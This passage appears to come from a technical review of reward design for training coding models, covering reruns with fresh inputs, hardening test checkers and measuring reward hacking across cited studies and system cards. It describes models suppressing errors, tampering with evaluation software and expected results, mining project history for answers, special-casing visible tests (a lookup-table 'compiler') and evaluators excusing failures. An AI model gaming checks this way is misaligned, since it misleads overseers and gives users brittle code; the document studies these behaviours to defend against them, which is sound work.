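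The comparison also depends on how many brittle solutions the reruns catch. Eight reruns at 57.5 seconds each take 460 seconds. If half of the passing solutions are brittle and the reruns catch them all, finding each one takes about 15 minutes of sandbox time, the same as one agent attempt. If only 1% are brittle, finding each one takes almost 13 hours.

Improving the tests once is usually a better first step than rerunning solutions with new input values. In the Code-A1 experiment, a fixed suite from a trained test writer came within 0.2 points of tests that kept changing. Reruns are more useful for conditions that an ordinary test suite can't vary, such as a clean sandbox or another Python version. It also makes sense to keep a few reruns with fresh inputs to catch what the improved suite misses.

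## How models can exploit the added checks

Once reruns count towards the reward, training reinforces any behaviour that passes them, even if it doesn't improve reliability. The table lists four such exploits. Most of the evidence comes from training with ordinary tests or from deliberate attacks on checkers, so it shows that these exploits are possible but not how common they would be under a rerun reward.

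| Exploit | Status |
|---|---|
| Fitting the generator of new conditions instead of the task | Observed in training with fixed tests, only argued for reruns |
| Suppressing errors so that the program never visibly fails | Observed in training with test-based rewards |
| Avoiding ambitious solutions | Observed in a related form in Composer, only argued for reruns |
| Writing easy tests for one's own code | Argued |

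### Fitting the generator instead of the task

Suppose the generator for the CSV task never puts two sales on the same date. A program that fails only on repeated dates then passes every rerun. The formula qᵏ still applies, but q is the share of the generator's inputs that the program handles correctly, which is 1, so more reruns from the same generator can't expose the error. A program might also recognise a rerun, perhaps by its folder name, and behave differently during it.

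Models adapt to fixed checks. In *The Verification Horizon*, 8.8% of one model's training attempts contained "evaluator-aware patching", or fixes written with the checker in mind. The evidence for changing conditions comes from attacks on a checker instead of training. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack KernelBench's checker while another repaired it. One of the lasting repairs made the random seeds unpredictable, because a program that can predict the seed can predict the inputs.

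The designer should therefore draw the seed outside the sandbox after the agent has stopped, and give reruns ordinary-looking names and dates. Several generators also help, especially if one is used only for measurement.

Varied training conditions may also make a model less dependent on any one of them. *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) describes training a model with four small harnesses (software that connects a model to its tools). The model's success rate with three unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% before training to 66% after. Without a comparison to a model trained on a single harness, it is unclear how much the variety contributed.

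### Programs that never visibly fail

A program can catch every error and return a default value, such as zero or an empty list. If the rerun compares the output with the right answer, this works only when the default happens to be right. But if the rerun checks only that the program finishes, as Huang and colleagues' score does for new inputs, the program passes every time.

*AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, suggests that training encourages models to hide errors because human raters and simple tests penalise a crash more than a wrong result. This explanation is a hypothesis, but Xiaomi's developers observed the behaviour when they reviewed models trained on test results alone. The models increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed input validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. The finding is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

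Models trained with an additional grader tended to write smaller, more precise patches. The grader is another language model that compares the attempts at a task and gives each passing solution a quality factor f between 0 and 1. The new advantage of a passing solution is

A′ = λ · f · A, with λ = ΣA / Σ(f · A)

Here A is the solution's reward minus the group mean, and both sums cover the passing solutions. If four of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5. If two of those are clean (f = 1) and two suppress errors (f = 0.5), the advantage rises to +0.67 for each clean one and falls to +0.33 for each of the others. Training still makes the error-suppressing patches more likely, but less strongly than before.

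A rerun can reverse this by supplying an invalid input for which the task requires an error. The two patches that return a default value then fail, so only the two clean patches pass out of eight attempts. The clean patches each have an advantage of +0.75, and the other attempts each have −0.25. The prompt must state which inputs should cause an error.

### Avoiding ambitious solutions

Reruns sometimes reject correct solutions, and if they reject unusual ones more often, a model may learn to avoid unusual solutions. The closest case observed in training is Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits.

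Reruns could create this incentive under Dai and colleagues' kernel reward, which ranges from −1 for a wrong kernel to 3 for the fastest. A safe but slow design earns 1, while a fast one that works 60% of the time earns 1.4 on average. If the designer adds ten reruns that each wrongly reject the fast design 5% of the time, the fast design's success rate falls to 36% and its average reward to 0.44, so the slow design becomes the better choice.

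Stricter checks reject more legitimate solutions. When Zhong and colleagues also repaired the checkers for 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, debugging a statistical model, a new test compared intermediate calculations with those in a reference solution. It rejected solutions that added regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting.

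The problem was much worse in KernelBench, where the researchers tested each repair only on the reference solution. Some repairs blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels, which the reference never used. At several stages, the checker rejected every honest kernel. Nobody trained a model on these checkers, but such training would probably have pushed the model towards imitating the reference.

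Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, guard against this in three ways. A model reviews each repair, the system replays known legitimate solutions, and a new agent tries to solve the task from scratch. In one task, the repaired checker accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected the new agent's because the checker left out a required file. With the three safeguards, 91.2% of honest attempts passed, compared with 71.2% without them.

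### One model writing both code and tests

Code-A1 trains separate models for code and tests because a single model could earn reward by writing easy tests for itself. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a single model but rewards its tests for telling correct programs from wrong ones:

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

Here p_u is the probability that the test is correct. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability p₀₁ and a faulty test with probability p₀₀. If correct programs pass every correct test and fail every faulty one, μ, like J earlier, is a correct program's chance of passing minus a wrong program's. A test that every program passes scores 0, and a correct test that rejects 60% of wrong programs scores 0.6. A separate set of trusted tests determines which programs are correct, so the model can't improve this score by writing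 easy tests.

A separate evaluator model can still be lenient. The Qwen Team used existing models to evaluate whole repositories that other models had written. Although the team had not trained them to be lenient, the evaluators sometimes fixed bugs before testing the code, ran the repository's own tests instead of writing new ones, or excused failures. It is therefore safer to give the evaluator read-only access to the code and have a program record the test results.

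### Attacking the checker before training

A designer can find many weaknesses before any model trains on the reward. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray tests checkers for mathematical answers, tool calls and short Python programs by fuzzing:

1. Generate many wrong answers by systematically changing known examples.
2. Run both the checker and a stricter version of it on each answer.
3. Examine every answer that only the original checker accepts.
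4. Add a check that rejects it, then repeat with new kinds of changes.

The original checkers, which contained deliberate bugs, accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Accepting only returned values, not printed text, lowered the rate for programs from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests lowered it to zero. The stricter versions accepted no wrong answers, but this result covers only the cases that Ray generated.

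Such bugs are easy to find by trial and error. A search using only the rewards found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four tries in every trial. However, the search chose from a fixed set of possible answers, and Ray did not train a language model, so the speed may differ in real training.

Ray also tested three existing open-source checkers. One accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematical answers, and all 10 were partial answers. Another accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for the first. The third rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A rerun that crashes on every submission would look equally strict, so the designer should always test it on correct solutions too.

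Xiaomi's developers removed leftover patches, build logs, caches and later project history from their training environments, and blocked network access. They then had an agent search for other ways to obtain the solution or pass without doing the task, starting from examples seen in early training. The agent found many that the developers had not observed, including leaks that their cleanup had missed. They repaired the environments and reran the agent until it found no exploits in any of them.

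An environment may still be exploitable even if an agent searches for exploits and finds none. If the agent fails in all 20 attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model equally good at finding exploits would find at least one in 91% of groups of 16 attempts.

The developers therefore also audited attempts throughout training and gave confirmed hacks zero reward. The confirmed share stayed below 2%. This is encouraging, but 2% of the about 25,000 attempts in a training step would be 500. The grader that withheld the reward checked for solutions that relied on a leaked or outside answer, so it may have missed other exploits. The search's contribution is also hard to judge because there is no comparison run without it.

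### How long one round of repairs lasts

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash attacked and repaired the checkers, and stronger models then tested the repaired versions. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with published exploits fell from 62% to 0% by the eighth round and stayed there. That result includes a later correction to repairs that had blocked honest kernels. But the attacking agent, which could read the checker, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

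The results on Terminal Bench were weaker. Success with published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and success without such hints fell from 39% to 17%. Some tasks cannot be repaired by changing the checker alone. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the sandbox the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

Zeng and colleagues compared repairing checkers repeatedly with repairing them once, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna repaired the checkers, then the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacked them. The single repair used up to 15 successful attacks collected beforehand. The table's second and third columns show the share of attacks that succeeded.

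| State of the checker | Attacker sees only the task | Attacker can read the checker | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Then one repair | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Or 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair works better than a single repair because each repair can introduce a new weakness or leave another one exposed. In one task, the attacker disabled a library comparison function that the tests used. The repair model wrote its own function, and the next attack tampered with that. Later attacks faked answers or stopped the tests early. All three of Opus 5's attacks on this task failed after the final repair, while all three succeeded against the version repaired only once.

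Letting the attacking agent read the checker during repairs also makes the finished checker harder to exploit. When Opus 5 could read the finished checker, its success rate was 63.1% if the attacking agent had been able to read the checker during repairs, and 91.2% if it had not.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary training, because the researchers told the attackers to cheat. However, reinforcement learning gives a model many more attempts. Neither group trained a model on the repaired checkers, so it is unknown how much hacking the remaining weaknesses would cause.

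### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon*, from June 2026, concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a model improves, and that checks must therefore develop with it. Its clearest evidence comes from repository tasks. The Qwen Team removed later commits from each project's history, blocked network access where the task didn't need it, and then looked for suspicious behaviour in the model's training attempts. Overall, 60.0% of those attempts passed.

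| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

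Attempts that showed any of the first five behaviours had below-average pass rates. The team takes this as a sign that the protections had removed much of the behaviours' benefit, but the table has no figures from before the protections, and all the associations with passing are weak. The behaviour was still common. Before adding their own defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the project's history in 4.6 to 20.5% of attempts, a rate similar to or lower than the one here.

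The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, file access and network use, and penalised suspicious steps. After each stretch of training, another agent reviewed recent attempts and added new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a listed shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
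| Passed with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell, but far more attempts passed without using a listed shortcut. Without the monitor, the rate of these shortcut-free passes dropped sharply late in training, while the total pass rate could remain high. This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a particular test-based reward as training continues.

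The experiment is much weaker evidence that checks must keep changing. The same monitor supplied the penalty and decided which passes counted as clean, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would avoid the penalty and count as clean. The experiment also compared an updated monitor only with no monitor, so a fixed monitor might have worked just as well.

The team's work on websites points to the same conclusion. Models learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores from a judge that looked only at code and screenshots. Replacing it with a judge that operated the page was enough to avoid this problem in that experiment, without any further updates.

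*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly. The theorem applies to updated checkers as much as to fixed ones, and it doesn't rule out a fixed checker that is accurate on the programs a model writes for a particular task.

Two earlier experiments count against the general claim. Helff and colleagues found almost no hacking gap over 500 steps with their renamed check. Lu and colleagues made repairs before training and copied them to similar repositories, which kept hacking at 0.05%. Both experiments used small models and fairly short runs, so a stronger model might still have found a way to hack.

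The claim is convincing for repository tasks, where the tests cover only part of what users want and agents have many ways to find an answer, but it is unproven for narrow tasks with a precise specification. One could test it directly by training two copies of a model, one with a fixed monitor and one with an updated monitor, and grading both with a third check that neither run used.

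## Measuring whether brittle solutions became rarer

To test a rerun reward, a designer trains one copy of a model with the fixed check and another with reruns. The designer then needs to grade both copies in the same way, using a check that neither run used in training.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both copies should start from the same weights and train on the same tasks, with the same prompts, sampling settings and number of steps. If anything but the reward differs, nobody can tell what caused the result. Reruns add sandbox time, so training with them costs more for the same number of steps. To test whether reruns are worth the extra money, the designer can add a third training run and spend the same amount on better fixed tests.

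The comparison also needs several pairs of runs with different random seeds, because two runs with the same reward can give very different results. Each pair gives only one independent difference, even though each trained model writes thousands of programs during grading, because all of a model's programs come from the same training run. With five pairs, the rerun copy would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five by luck, so even five wins would be only moderate evidence.

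The grading should use new tasks, tests that weren't used to compute either reward, and kinds of change that were absent from both copies' training. If the training reruns and the evaluation both rename customers and shuffle rows, a model can do well just by handling new names and row orders. Changing the clock or the Python version instead would show whether it writes more robust programs in general. *AgentRobustBench* took this approach by leaving tool errors out of training and then testing on them.

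The hidden tests also have to be inaccessible to the agent. Cursor describes one agent that found a web page with a benchmark's hidden tests and official fixes. Another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the expected error message.

### Counting errors and ability separately

A pass rate combines three things that a designer needs to know separately. If c is the share of solutions that are truly correct, a the chance that a wrong one passes, and b the chance that a correct one fails, then

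pass rate = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

Two quite different models can have the same pass rate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct solutions (c) | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong solutions that pass (a) | 20% | 7.5% |
| Correct solutions that fail (b) | 0% | 5% |
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong solutions among those that pass | 17% | 5% |

Model B is better in every way that matters to a user. Showing this requires checking which solutions are actually correct, at least for a sample that includes both passes and failures.

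The brittle share of passes in the last row can also fall without brittle solutions becoming rarer. If a model's correct passes rise from 50 to 65 per 100 attempts while its brittle passes stay at 10, the brittle share falls from 17% to 13%. The designer should count brittle solutions per attempt as well as per pass, and report the share of correct solutions alongside, as with the hacking gap.

### Three tests against a hundred

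Zhang's July 2026 experiment follows much of this design. It compares two fixed test suites without reruns, but it isolates the effect of a stronger check on training.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang wrote down the main measure and the criteria for success before running the experiment, then repeated it with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

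After training, each model wrote eight programs for each of 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. The programs from both sets of runs were graded with the extra tests in MBPP+ and HumanEval+.

During training, the Qwen runs with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On the new tasks, the runs with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), and the one-sided 95% upper bound on their advantage was 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable. Six ways of calculating the bound gave values between 0.70 and 1.07. The overall bound was also below 1.5 for the other two models, although the bound for Llama on the MBPP tasks alone was not.

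The stronger tests had a slight advantage in this comparison because the grading tests came from the same project as their reward, which makes the small gain more convincing. But with either reward, the Qwen runs improved on the starting model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points over all the tasks. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment therefore rules out a loss that is large in absolute terms, but not one that is large relative to the gain from training.

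The comparison also used only five seeds, and Zhang notes that true differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points could go unnoticed. Given how much the results varied between seeds, it would take about 19 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

### What the extra reward paid for

Only part of the 8.37 points is inflation. The audit described earlier confirmed errors in only 47.57% of the Qwen programs that failed the extra tests. Many of these programs come from the same few tasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%.

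The other failures include some instructive faults in the tests:

- One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution overwrote its running maximum, so 48 of the 102 extra tests expected answers that a correct program would not give.
- Another task accepts only whole numbers, but three of its extra tests supplied decimal-type values such as 1000000.0.
- A third asks the program to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. The reference also required the rest of each name to be lowercase, and 38 of 111 tests rejected programs that followed the task statement.

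Finding such faults took several attempts. Under the first set of rules for judging the programs, 68.84% counted as wrong. The figure fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the rules excluded more failures caused by the tests. Before that, Zhang had checked small samples by hand. In a sample of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on properties of the tests, and in a later sample of 20 supposedly confirmed errors, six were not errors. Anyone who measures a rerun reward should expect similar trouble and allow time to check the stricter tests.

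The confirmed share was 45.37% for the deepseek model and 62.78% for Llama. The Llama figure is less reliable because Zhang checked those failures less thoroughly and some of them involve code with syntax errors.

### Finding the weak tasks before training

An audit predicted which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones.

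On leakier tasks, a larger share of the reward later tended to go to false positives. The rank correlation was 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. It was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 training tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded Qwen programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

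The audit needs only 4,000 programs for 250 tasks and no training. It could also save a lot of repair work, since fixing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. For some of those tasks, the extra tests are the ones that need fixing.

A clean audit result is less certain. Training runs later exposed false positives in 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean. The median one of these tasks had 14 passing programs in the audit, and even if all 14 also pass the extra tests, the true leakiness could be as high as 19%.

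The audit works because the errors existed before training. Zhang picked 11 tasks on which the trained models repeatedly produced a typical wrong output. In nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Other ways of combining the three models' results gave seven and ten tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed errors came from different programs, so the models were not repeating a single exploit.

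Training could do little to correct these errors, because the original tests reward an incorrect program that passes as highly as a correct one, and often there was no correct program to reward. On the leakiest tasks, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and failures contained a correct solution, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks. This may also explain why the stronger tests improved results so little, since a group without a correct program provides no training signal under a stricter check.

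### How far the result carries

The largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems need only short functions. A stronger model would find correct solutions more often, so better tests might help it more. The stronger model might also find exploits that a small model can't.

Longer training is less of a concern, at least up to 800 steps. Zhang retrained the deepseek and Llama models for that long, with three seeds per reward, and none of the 12 runs showed clear growth in the share of groups whose only passing programs were wrong. This is good evidence for the deepseek model but weaker evidence for Llama, where the experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. All the runs used the same 250 training tasks, so they don't show what would happen on other tasks.

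Weak tests may do more harm on particular kinds of task. On the 47 new MBPP tasks that the audit marked as leaky, the Qwen runs with stronger tests did 1.60 points better, but five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference. The deepseek runs with stronger tests did 1.39 points worse on the same kind of task. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, so it justifies little more than another experiment.

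The type of weakness probably matters most, as the contrast with the renamed-train experiment suggested. In the experiment with online repairs, where many repositories also shared a weakness, the stronger checks improved results on new tasks by much more than 0.20 points. Rerun rewards may therefore help most when the same shortcut works across many tasks.

### Programs that work one feature at a time

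Tests can miss more in larger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 complete systems from written specifications. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then combined the features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification already demands these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The gap is

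Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

This resembles the hacking gap, but Zhao and colleagues didn't train any models. The agents improved their programs over many steps by running the visible tests, and an outer program chose which version to develop further.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer program chose versions. Weaker models generally had larger gaps.

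The gap also grew with the size of the reference solution. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex had to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When given one of those programs, its "compiler" looked up the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible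 tests, so selection by a weak check favoured special-casing even without any training.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing each one, so an honest programmer who saw only the visible tests might also leave a gap. The benchmark doesn't include such a programmer as a baseline. The gap is still a useful measure of brittleness, because users will combine features whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

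The closest thing to a baseline is a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built with human supervision, using a large public collection of C test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the public collection doesn't test. But 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that collection, so about half of them were not really held out for this compiler. The 14.5-point gap would probably be larger if all the hidden tests had been new to it.

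### Whether better visible tests close the gap

Zhao and colleagues also tried showing the agents tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points in the database task, grew by 25 points in the C compiler task, and hardly changed in several others. They suggest that such tests help when the agent can fix the problem but didn't know about it.

In these results, the gap between the visible and hidden scores could shrink even if the program was no better, because adding hard tests to the visible set can lower the visible score. This is another reason to report the hidden score alongside the gap.

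Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap either. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up GPU kernels for 100 steps and then put the kernels into complete models. In 73.8% of the kernel runs, the kernel was faster on its own but did not make the model train faster. The gap between the success rates for kernels alone and kernels in complete models grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Running finished kernels inside a complete model would therefore be a good condition to hold out for measurement.

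The size of these gaps may already be out of date. The main experiments used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports further gains in agentic coding.

### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 154 hard contest problems. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. These held-out tests added little beyond a model judge.

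Across the 462 runs, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one:

| What was wrong | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as listed outputs | 7 |
| A rule of thumb that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| Honest solution, but too slow | 3 |
| Honest solution that missed an edge case | 1 |

The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three programs from Claude Code used a rule of thumb that happened to pass every test, visible and hidden. Such a program might solve small inputs correctly and return 0 for every large one. When GPT-5 judged solutions to problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cases.

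That record is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the dataset contained only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking. In addition, people reviewed the solutions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so an exploit that every method missed would usually not be counted among the judge's misses.

Much of the disagreement between EvilGenie and SpecBench comes from their methods. EvilGenie looked for cheating, so it counted an honest program that failed a hidden test as a false alarm, while SpecBench measured whether the program worked, so it counted the same failure as a fault correctly caught. EvilGenie's hidden tests were also a random part of the original suite and had the same gaps as the visible tests, whereas SpecBench's hidden tests check something that its visible tests leave out.

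Large programs are also harder to judge. A judge can read a whole contest solution, but it would struggle to notice in 30,000 lines of code that two features don't work together. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases, and cite work in which judges did much worse on repository tasks than on contest problems.

Judges may also have trouble with errors made by strong models. Zhang had language models read programs without running them and measured the chance that a judge would rate a correct program above a false positive, where guessing would give 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 on the small Qwen model's programs but only 0.62 on its own. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79 on the Qwen model's programs and 0.64 on its own. The two judges did no better on each other's programs, which suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to detect regardless of which model is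 judging. These results are exploratory and come from two judges on one benchmark.

Hidden tests of a different kind should be the main measure of whether a reward made brittle solutions rarer. A judge can then help sort the failures into cheating and honest mistakes.

### Special-casing rates in developers' system cards

Developers publish some rates of their own in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. According to Gabor and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports rates of reward hacking on coding tasks that invite it, measured with hidden tests and with a classifier. The rate for the older Sonnet 4 was 5% with the hidden tests and 14% with the classifier, while the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 1% with either method. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not publish the tasks or say how accurate the classifier was.

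In 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models cheat on coding tasks that have no honest solution, so any program that passes must have exploited the tests. The table combines figures from two summaries of Anthropic's model cards, *Reward Hacking* for Claude Mythos Preview and All Things How for Opus 4.7.

| Model | No special instruction | Told not to exploit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
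| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 when neither was told not to, but telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating much more in Opus 4.7. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of only 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts.

Rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence about ordinary work, where a model can often succeed honestly. They also depend heavily on what makes the tasks impossible. Gabor and colleagues compared their nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers with an earlier benchmark whose tests required wrong answers. GPT-5 exploited the tests in 44% of their problems and around 0% of the earlier benchmark's. The researchers think models may list an answer more readily when it is at least valid.

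The detection method also affects the figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected the model's score on a web-search benchmark from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better detector found nine more unintended solutions.

None of these figures can show whether a particular reward works, because successive models also differ in size, data and other aspects of training. A developer could test this by training two versions of one model that differ only in the reward and publishing both versions' results on the same hidden tests.
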